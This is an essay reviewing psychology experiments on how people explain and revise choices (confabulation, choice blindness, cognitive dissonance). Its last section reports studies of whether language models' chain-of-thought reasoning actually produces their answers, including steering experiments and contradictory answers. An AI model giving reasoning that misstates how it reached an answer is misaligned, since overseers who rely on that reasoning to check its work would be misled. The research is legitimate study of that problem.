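Image theory's formula leaves out good features, so they can't make up for violations, and the theory needs no common scale for benefits. But the formula adds violations together, which requires a scale on which a person can compare breaking one principle with breaking another.

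It can also give a different result from a simple veto. Suppose every negative rating in Ana's table is a violation, all violations matter equally, and she tolerates one. The train has one violation and the drive has two, so she rejects the drive. If she then adds up the ratings for the train and the call, she takes the train. The simple veto rejected the train and kept the drive because it depends on the size of a single bad rating, regardless of how many there are.

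Beach and Strom tested the theory in 1989 by asking people to play job seekers and read about the features of various jobs. People rejected a job after finding about four features that violated their requirements, and the number of good features they had also seen made little difference. Good features mattered mainly when people decided they had read enough to accept a job. This is direct evidence against simple adding, since someone who added would tolerate more violations in a job with more advantages. But participants were only imagining that they needed a job, and the experiment counted features instead of varying how good they were, so it doesn't show that people would turn down a job with four drawbacks and an enormous salary.

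In 1992 van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach studied what happens after screening. People used some information to narrow down a set of options, then received more information about the remaining ones. They evaluated these almost entirely on the new information, as if the earlier information mattered only for screening.

This matters for anyone who hopes to combine vetoes with adding. After Ana vetoes the train because of money, the drive totals +1 and the call +3, so she should make the call. If she ignores money in the second stage because she has already used it, both plans score +2 and she no longer has any reason to prefer the call.

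### Telling the rules apart

The clearest way to distinguish adding from a veto is to improve a rejected plan without changing what is wrong with it. If the hotel became so expensive that the money rating fell to −6, the train would total +1 and Ana would prefer the call even if she added up the ratings. Raising the friendship rating from +5 to +8, perhaps because her friend has no other visitors, would bring the train back to +4. Ana would then choose the train if she added up the ratings, but not if the money rating could veto it.

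People do describe some of their values as vetoes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes between theories in which people weigh all their moral considerations and theories in which some "protected values" act as vetoes. But a person who adds up values would also refuse an offer if they rated the violation at −1,000 and the benefit at less than 1,000. Since an experimenter can only offer a limited benefit, an experiment can show at most that no benefit within a certain range was enough.

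A second test uses options that seem equally good. If Ana adds up her values and two plans tie, a small discount on one should lead her to choose it. If her values have no common measure, she might hesitate just as much after the discount. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* distinguishes conflict from indifference for a similar reason, and cites experiments in which people who felt conflicted were more likely to put off choosing, take the default or look for more options. Someone who adds but is unsure of her own ratings might also hesitate, so this test works best with values people have had time to think about.

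Many of the findings fit a process in which people first screen options and then add up the values of those that remain. The dinner experiment by Morris and colleagues looks like an example, but finding two stages isn't enough to show that the first consists of vetoes. Which dishes came to mind depended on how much people generally liked them, and a person could have arrived at that general liking by adding up taste, cost and convenience.

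The combination also leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. Screening gives Ana fewer comparisons to make, but she still has to choose between a drive that is better for her friendship and a call that is better for her budget and her rest. Sripada would say that she can weigh these values against each other, and Walasek and Brown would disagree.

The limits people use to screen options may themselves depend on a trade-off. Ana may refuse to pay for a hotel when her friend has a broken leg, but she would probably pay if her friend were dying. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) allows for something like this, because in its model people screen options by the balance of gains and losses, and their tolerance for a lopsided trade-off varies with the situation. If Ana's spending limit rises with the importance of the visit, the value of helping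 her friend compensates for the money she spends, and her veto results from a trade-off she makes when she sets the limit. An experimenter could test this by making the friend's condition more serious while keeping the price of the hotel the same, and seeing whether the limit changes.

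## Experiments on how people explain and revise their choices

If Ana turns down the train, she will probably say that the hotel cost too much. An experimenter could check this by lowering the hotel's price and seeing whether she changes her mind. Psychologists have used versions of this method for decades. They alter something that might influence a choice, compare what people do, and ask them for their reasons. Some of these experiments test whether the reasons people give are what caused their choices. Others test whether choosing something, or explaining the choice, changes what people prefer.

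### Influences that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

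In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

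People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted that the description would have much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

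In an older experiment on how a plan fragment comes to mind, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people didn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord moving, and then they typically thought of it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even when Maier pressed them. He also showed some people a useless hint before the helpful one, and all of them said the useless one had helped.

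So people can be wrong about why an idea occurred to them. The results are weaker evidence that their other reasons are false. Of every 100 students who learned a cue, about 20 gave the expected word, and about 10 would have given it anyway. For roughly half of those who said "Tide", then, the cue made no difference, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been correct. The other half may have needed both the cue and their mother's example. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the influences they tested were often only part of the cause, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

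In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford (2020) argues that the stocking experiment is compatible with rational choice. The researchers discovered the effect of position by comparing many shoppers, but each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice. Stafford also thinks it can be reasonable to give an implausible answer when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of four identical pairs of stockings is best.

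*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper handles the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest to her although it is no softer than the others. Its position may be why it felt softest, but she may still be right that she chose it because it felt softest.

### Split-brain patients

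It is easier to establish which reasons were false with Gazzaniga's patients than with shoppers, because the experimenter knows what caused the action and knows that the hemisphere that speaks didn't receive this information. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere received a snowy scene. P.S. then had to choose related pictures from a set. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

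P.S. was probably right about why he chose the chicken, since his speaking hemisphere had seen the claw. He was wrong about why he chose the shovel, but gave both explanations in the same matter-of-fact way. If people can't tell their confabulations from their accurate explanations, their confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate.

These experiments can't show how often this happens to anyone else. Few people have had the operation, and all of them had severe epilepsy. The operation also cut the speaking hemisphere off from information it normally receives. Stafford therefore thinks such cases show that people can rationalise but are not evidence that they do it all the time.

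### Moral verdicts without reasons

Haidt's theory of moral judgement draws on a different kind of interview. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy gave 30 students several stories to judge. In one, siblings called Julie and Mark have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students thought this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of pregnancy or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded it. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

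Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the students did have reasons, which the interviewer had refused to accept. People may doubt that sex between siblings is harmless, even when a story describes it that way. They may also think that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When the researchers left out everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that the judgement was based on it. They first asked people to state their reasons in their own words, then checked whether those who appealed to harm applied the same principle to other risky activities. Few people stated the reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently. Some of the others admitted they had no reason.

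Neither test is decisive. Royzman's test counts someone as having a reason if she recognises it when she sees it, but she could also recognise a reason she had never thought of before. McHugh's test requires a consistency that people may lack even when a reason does influence them, as when someone avoids beef because of the climate but still flies to Spain.

Dumbfounding also differs from confabulation. A dumbfounded person keeps her verdict after losing her arguments, so the verdict apparently didn't depend on them. But she says she has no reason instead of inventing another. If an interpreter in the brain supplies an explanation whenever one is missing, it should have supplied one here.

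### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three of those times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

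People noticed the swap immediately about 13% of the time, or at most 26% if we include everyone who later said they had suspected something. The rest usually explained why they preferred the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

The researchers later tested other kinds of choice. In a supermarket, they asked shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples. To test attitudes, they gave people a questionnaire on a clipboard and used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of some statements after people had answered. Someone who had agreed that an act was wrong would then appear to have agreed that it was permissible. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, they altered people's answers to a political survey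 to move their overall scores towards the other side.

| What the researchers altered | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces (2005) | 120 | People noticed at most 26% of swaps |
| Jam and tea (2010) | 180 | People noticed no more than a third of swaps |
| Moral opinions (2012) | 160 | 69% of people accepted at least one of two reversed statements |
| Political opinions (2013) | 162 | People noticed no more than 22% of altered answers |

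In the study of moral opinions, 53% of people argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. In the political study, 92% accepted the altered overall score.

Johansson and colleagues also compared people's explanations for swapped faces with their explanations for faces they had chosen. The two sets were similarly detailed, emotional and certain. This raises the possibility that people construct their ordinary explanations in the same way.

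The similarity is weak evidence for that, because a true explanation and a false one can sound alike. Someone explaining a real choice can draw on her memory of it, which matches the photograph in her hand. After a swap, the photograph is misleading, and she may instead answer the easier question of what is attractive about that face. People are also more likely to notice a swap when they had a strong preference or a clear reason. The unnoticed swaps therefore probably involve mostly choices that people cared little about and may never have had much reason for.

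The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that people often don't check an explanation of a choice against their memory of making it, even when they chose only seconds ago and the subject is a political issue during an election campaign.

### When people report their reasons accurately

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A fairer test would use influences that people normally treat as reasons. Adam Morris and colleagues ran such a test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They asked people to make many choices between options with several features, used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, and compared these estimates with the weights people reported. The reports were often accurate.

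For example, suppose Ana will regularly pay £20 more for a train that saves an hour, but won't pay £30. Her choices show that saving an hour is worth between £20 and £30 to her. Her report is accurate if she says it is worth about £25, but not if she says she doesn't care about speed.

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that Ana doesn't need to observe her own thinking to be this accurate, because she may just know what travellers usually care about. But that wouldn't tell her that she cares about speed much more than other people do. She could have learned this by noticing which trains she takes, as Bem suggests people learn about their own attitudes. Accurate reports therefore don't show how people get the information, but they do count against the claim that people's stated reasons are mostly false. Critics also reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows with more suitable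 statistical tests, and found that the participants had known something about what influenced them.

These findings are compatible with the stocking experiment, because people may know which features they weighed and how much each one mattered without knowing why a feature caught their attention or why an option occurred to them.

### How fixed preferences can appear to change

Even a false explanation could become true if it changes what the person wants. Much of the research on this possibility builds on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes and actions conflict, and they often relieve this by changing an attitude.

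In 1956, Jack Brehm tested this with what psychologists call the free-choice paradigm. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected item goes down. Researchers measure the effect like this:

spread = (change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating)

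For fifty years, psychologists took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can occur even when preferences don't change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives more information about what the person already liked.

Suppose a woman's true liking for each of two posters is either 6 or 8 out of 10, with equal probability. Each time she rates a poster, she is equally likely to rate it one point too high or one point too low. She rates both posters 7. Each could be a 6 that she overrated or an 8 that she underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. She then chooses the poster she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. When she rates them again, her new errors cancel out on average, so her average second rating of each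 poster equals her true liking for it.

| True liking for A and B | Her choice | Average second rating, chosen | Average second rating, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Either | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | A | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the four cases | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

She first rated both posters 7. Her rating of the chosen one has risen by half a point and her rating of the rejected one has fallen by half a point, so the spread is 1, although she likes each poster as much as before. If she picked the poster she liked less a quarter of the time, the average spread would fall to 0.5.

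Chen and Risen offered a proof that this must happen whenever ratings and choices both reflect fixed preferences imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the proof wrongly assumes the gap between the two ratings will stay the same on average when the items are rated again. Suppose the woman in our example rates poster A at 9 and poster B at 5. With errors of one point, she can give these ratings only if her true likings are 8 and 6. She chooses A, and her second ratings average 8 and 6. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 2, so the spread is −2.

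Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that the spread is positive when the two items start with equal ratings, as in our table, but showed that it can be negative when they start further apart. They conclude that the classic design is flawed but that decades of positive results remain informative, since the flaw doesn't always bias results in the same direction. This argument is weaker than it sounds because researchers testing dissonance theory have usually picked items with nearly equal ratings, where the flaw tends to produce a positive spread.

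Researchers had also compared difficult choices with easy ones, because dissonance theory predicts a bigger spread after difficult ones. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments on imaginary people with fixed preferences. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy ones hardly any. An easy choice adds little information because the ratings already show which item the person prefers. So this comparison can't separate dissonance from the statistical artefact.

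A similar mistake affected an experiment in which Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom gave four-year-olds choices between things they had seemed to like equally. Call them A, B and C. Children who had chosen A over B then had to choose between B and C. They took B only 37% of the time, and the researchers inferred that rejecting B had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen reply that there are six possible orders of preference, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of these three:

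- A, then B, then C
- A, then C, then B
- C, then A, then B

B ranks above C in only one of the three orders. If the orders are equally likely, children with fixed preferences should take B about a third of the time. The right comparison for 37% is therefore about 33%, not the 50% the researchers used.

### Experiments that avoid the artefact

Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made their choice. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, and half made it after. The next experiment repeated this with 100 students, who were promised the print they chose. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart between the first and second rankings.

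| Experiment | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The students in the right-hand column hadn't yet made the choice, so it couldn't have affected their rankings. Most of the spread in the first experiment, and about half in the second, must therefore have another source. The remaining difference was unreliable in the first experiment and narrowly missed statistical significance in the second. Choosing may still have a real effect, but a much smaller one than the classic design would suggest.

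Other researchers have assigned the choices at random. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but a computer had determined the outcome. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used real choices. They paired one randomly selected item with something the person liked much less, so that she would choose it, and another with something she liked much more, so that she would reject it. In both studies, people later rated the chosen items more highly.

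Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that researchers had left negative results unpublished. These results are good evidence that choosing can change how people rate things.

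Stafford points out that ratings moved only slightly in Sharot's experiment, by about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In Brehm's original experiment they moved by about 0.9 on an eight-point scale, but that figure includes the artefact. Sharot's shift looks much larger when measured in standard deviations. From the test statistics Stafford reports, it works out at about half a standard deviation, because the size of the shift varied so little from person to person. An effect this consistent can still be too small to alter a choice, unless the options were almost tied.

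Some corrected experiments found no effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with real payments. As an invented example, suppose the original lottery offers a 50% chance of £10. Some people first choose between it and a 50% chance of £8, so they take it. Others choose between it and a 50% chance of £12, so they reject it. Everyone then chooses between the original lottery and an 80% chance of £6. If choosing something makes people like it more, the first group should pick the original lottery more often. In a large online experiment, whose design the journal had reviewed before the data came in, the two groups picked the original lottery almost equally often.

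This result counts against the idea that people like an option more simply because they remember having chosen it. It is less of a problem for dissonance theory, because someone who turns down an obviously worse lottery has nothing to regret. Lotteries with known odds may also leave people less room to change their minds than holidays or paintings do. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports a free-choice experiment that asked people to compare the items directly, and it also found no evidence that choosing had changed their preferences.

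### Arguing for something one opposes

Dissonance researchers have also persuaded people to act against their attitudes, a method called induced compliance. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the tasks more than students paid $20 did. On Festinger's theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 could feel more comfortable by deciding they had told the truth. Each group had only 20 students, and the difference was 1.4 points on an eleven-point scale.

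Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment. They asked people to write in favour of something they opposed, and either stressed that they had a choice or simply told them to write. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had only 30 participants and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

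In most of the laboratories, the students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. A third group, who were also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated their support for the fee increase from 1 to 9. Most had also rated their support at least a week earlier.

| Group | How free they felt to refuse | Support afterwards | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
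| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students felt freer when the experimenter told them that they could refuse, but this didn't change their support for the policy. The effect was −0.03 standard deviations and didn't vary reliably between laboratories. Arguing for the policy raised students' support slightly, by 0.26 standard deviations, but they still strongly opposed it.

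Festinger originally emphasised inconsistency more than freedom, so Vaidis and colleagues consider whether the smaller effect supports his theory. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up supporting the policy least. If discomfort drives people to change their attitudes, one might expect the opposite. This doesn't refute the theory, because the students who hated the policy most were probably both the most uncomfortable with the task and the hardest to persuade. The experiment also can't rule out a simpler explanation of the effect, that the students thought of some good arguments for higher fees and found them slightly convincing.

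*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* responds to the failed replication with evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and of hazing in student fraternities, where people have much more at stake than in a five-minute writing task. But studies of hazing can have the same problem as the free-choice experiments. Students who put up with a brutal initiation may like the fraternity more afterwards because they were keener to join in the first place. Chen and Risen make this point about initiation experiments, but say the classic ones avoided the problem because everyone agreed to go through with the initiation.

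### Preferences after a swapped choice

Choice-blindness experiments are another way to avoid the artefact. Johansson et al. (2013) swapped some of the faces people had chosen for the ones they had rejected, then asked them to choose from the same pairs again and to rate each face. After a swap, people chose the originally rejected face more often and rated it as more attractive when they saw it on its own. Chen and Risen's artefact can't easily explain this, because the first choice was evidence that people preferred the other face. Analysing only the swaps that people missed could still introduce selection bias, since people with weak preferences would be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the second time.

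Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether explaining a choice changes people's attitudes more than only believing they made it. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers, and the other to give arguments for them as well. People corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups' attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the change was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

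This is the most direct evidence that a false explanation can shape what a person thinks later. It also fits the multi-laboratory replication, in which people's attitudes changed when they produced arguments, whether or not they felt free to refuse. In both cases, thinking of reasons may matter more than having made a choice. If Ana tells her sister that she drove because trains are unreliable, she may be less inclined to consider a train next time, even if she actually drove because driving came to mind first.

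She may also forget that she ever thought differently. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. They then put three students who agreed with each other in a discussion with a well-prepared fourth who argued the opposite. Most of those who had supported busing ended up against it. When the researchers asked the students for their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers, the former supporters remembered having been more opposed to busing than the original opponents remembered being. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind.

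### How common, lasting and useful rationalisation is

The experiments show that people can confabulate and that a confabulated reason can influence them later. Tierney and Uhlmann write in *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations* that testing Cushman's claim that rationalising is useful would require measuring how common it is, whether people apply their rationalisations to later judgements, and whether they benefit from doing so.

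Tierney and Uhlmann cite studies that followed people over time and found that attitudes predicted later behaviour far better than behaviour predicted later attitudes. This suggests that people don't often revise their attitudes to fit what they have done. It doesn't show how often people explain their actions correctly, since someone whose attitudes never change can still be wrong about which one led her to act.

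The proportion of swaps that people miss in the laboratory depends on how similar the options are and how good the trick is, so it doesn't measure how often people are wrong about their real choices. The experimenters also supplied nearly all the options, so the results don't show whether people confabulate about fragments they dropped early. To test that, a researcher would have to influence which ideas come to mind while people make a plan, as Maier did with his cords, and then ask them why they hadn't considered the alternatives.

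There is some evidence that people carry a rationalisation over to new cases. In an experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues, people judged whether it was right to sacrifice some people to save others. The race of the victims affected which general principle they endorsed. When they faced a second dilemma with victims of a different race, they applied the principle they had just adopted. Strandberg's participants kept their altered attitudes for a week. There is much less evidence about longer periods and about choices with serious consequences.

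Most of the studies Tierney and Uhlmann describe are discouraging about the benefits of rationalisation. In one, people with negative automatic associations about overweight people were more likely to want overweight employees to pay higher insurance premiums, and they justified this by the cost. In another, people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more by gender and also considered themselves more objective. The researchers were looking for prejudice, so they were unlikely to find rationalisations that helped anyone. Tierney and Uhlmann suggest checking whether people who rationalise more are happier, more persuasive or better at their jobs.

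## Whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer

Psychologists have to infer what a person was thinking before she chose, but researchers can record a language model's internal activity before it starts to reason, and change that activity to see what happens. They can also delete the model's chain of thought or replace it with another one. And they can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, which nobody could do with Ana.

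*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily produce its answer just because it comes first. The model's internal activity may already settle the answer before it writes a word, which would make the reasoning post-hoc. Post-hoc reasoning can still be correct, just as someone who sees at once that 51 isn't a prime number can then write out a correct proof.

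### Taking the reasoning away

The simplest test is to remove some or all of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the 2023 study, the researchers cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after three sentences as after ten, the last seven apparently made no difference.

But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The written reasoning may have no effect on it, or the model may have two ways of reaching the answer and normally use the written one, just as someone who can do a sum in her head may still rely on paper. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without reasoning match mostly when the model already strongly favours one answer, while unfaithful reasoning is more common when it favours one only weakly. So the test is better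 at finding questions the model could have answered anyway than at finding false explanations.

A model does a certain amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so removing its reasoning also removes computation. A long chain of thought could therefore help even if its content were useless. To check for this, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) adds a second test, which replaces the reasoning with an equally long passage about a different puzzle. If the model gives the same answer after this replacement but not after removal, it needed the extra computation but not the content.

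Liu and colleagues score the effect of removal like this:

N = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Here p is the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and q is the probability that it gives the same answer without any. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the reasoning was necessary, and one near 0 that it made no difference. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

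| Probability with reasoning | Probability without | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.74 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.83 |

In the last row, the model would have given its answer nine times out of ten anyway, yet it scores higher than the model in the second row, whose answer becomes very rare. The score is therefore unreliable when a model is nearly certain. Liu and colleagues compare each model with itself before extra training, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the training also changes how certain the model is.

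### Reading the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined removal with two tests of internal activity. They used five models, two from Google's Gemma 2 series and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. The largest has 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

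- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone?
- Does a statement fit a short description of how three objects are ordered?
- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues first took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. This figure may understate how much the answers depended on the reasoning, because a model that guesses will repeat its earlier answer half the time. If 20% of the answers change, the model could be guessing on 40% of the questions.

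They then tried to predict each answer before the model had begun to reason. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded one of these lists at the last point before the reasoning started, for 500 questions per task. They averaged the lists for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

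w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the model's activity for each one pointed in the direction of w. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model ends up answering "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Task | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning | AUC across the five models |
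|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sport | 72% | 82% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Order of objects | 69% | 78% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The predictions were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and weakest on the ordering puzzles, where reasoning helped most. One would expect this if the models settle easy questions immediately and work out harder ones as they write.

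But a predictable answer can still come from reasoning. A teacher can predict what a good pupil will write for 17 × 3 before the pupil does the multiplication. The activity that Cox and colleagues recorded might represent a feature of the question that the reasoning then uses, such as the iPhone being out of place in 1945. They accept something close to this, since they think the direction w stands for general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer when they apply to a particular question.

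On the sport questions, the larger Gemma model's answers were highly predictable, with an AUC of 0.96, yet 52% of them changed when dots replaced the reasoning, about as many as if the model had been guessing. The model may have needed the written steps to use information it already had. Or the dots themselves may have disrupted its answers, since it got 78% of the sport questions right when asked to answer without reasoning.

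### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

To find out whether this early activity affects the answer, Cox and colleagues changed it. While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of w to its activity x at every step:

new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. A hard enough push in any direction will damage a model's thinking until it guesses, and guessing alone would change about half the answers. The experiment therefore also included equally large pushes in random directions. Pushing along w changed more answers than random pushes did in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random pushes affected them less.

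Cox and colleagues then looked at what the models wrote when a push led them to a wrong answer. They used another model, GPT-5 mini, to classify the reasoning by whether it contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from it. The table shows the results for a random sample of 200 cases.

| Reasoning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, answer follows (confabulation) | Lionel Messi is a basketball player, so he could plausibly shoot a free throw | 47 |
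| True premises, answer doesn't follow | Limes are the cheapest fruit, so it is implausible that limes are the cheapest | 40 |
| False premise, answer doesn't follow | An action is fine because of a "choyevness" (not a word) | 108 |
| No fault found | | 5 |

When GPT-5 mini classified the same 200 cases again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. More than half the sample was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the pushes got stronger.

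The invented fact about Messi resembles the explanation that Gazzaniga's split-brain patient gave for pointing to a shovel. In both cases the experimenters had caused the response, and the explanation left that cause out. But the model's false premise may have helped produce its answer. The push might have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and it might then have reasoned correctly from that premise to the wrong answer.

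Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain cases like the limes, where the answer changed but the premises stayed true. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so the push may have changed the final word directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push just before the answer. So far, the experiment shows that activity of a kind present before the reasoning can change the answer, but not whether it normally bypasses the reasoning to do so.

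Misleading reasoning can change a model's correct answer even when the model doesn't need written reasoning to reach it. Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' correct reasoning with similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers, whereas replacing the reasoning with dots had changed at most 14%. Misleading reasoning had less effect on the social acceptability questions, where it changed between 10% and 38% of the answers.

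### Contradictory reasons for ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for post-hoc reasoning without altering the models or their text. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, where the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no. For example, one question might ask whether film A came out later than film B, and the other whether film B came out later than film A. Fifteen models, most of them leading ones from 2024 and early 2025, answered every question ten times.

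In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no, and its reasoning was that comparing places on different continents in this way makes no sense. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

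Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally favored one answer, yes or no, on that type of question, and its mistakes favored the same answer. By this standard, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek R1 was unfaithful on 0.37% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs.

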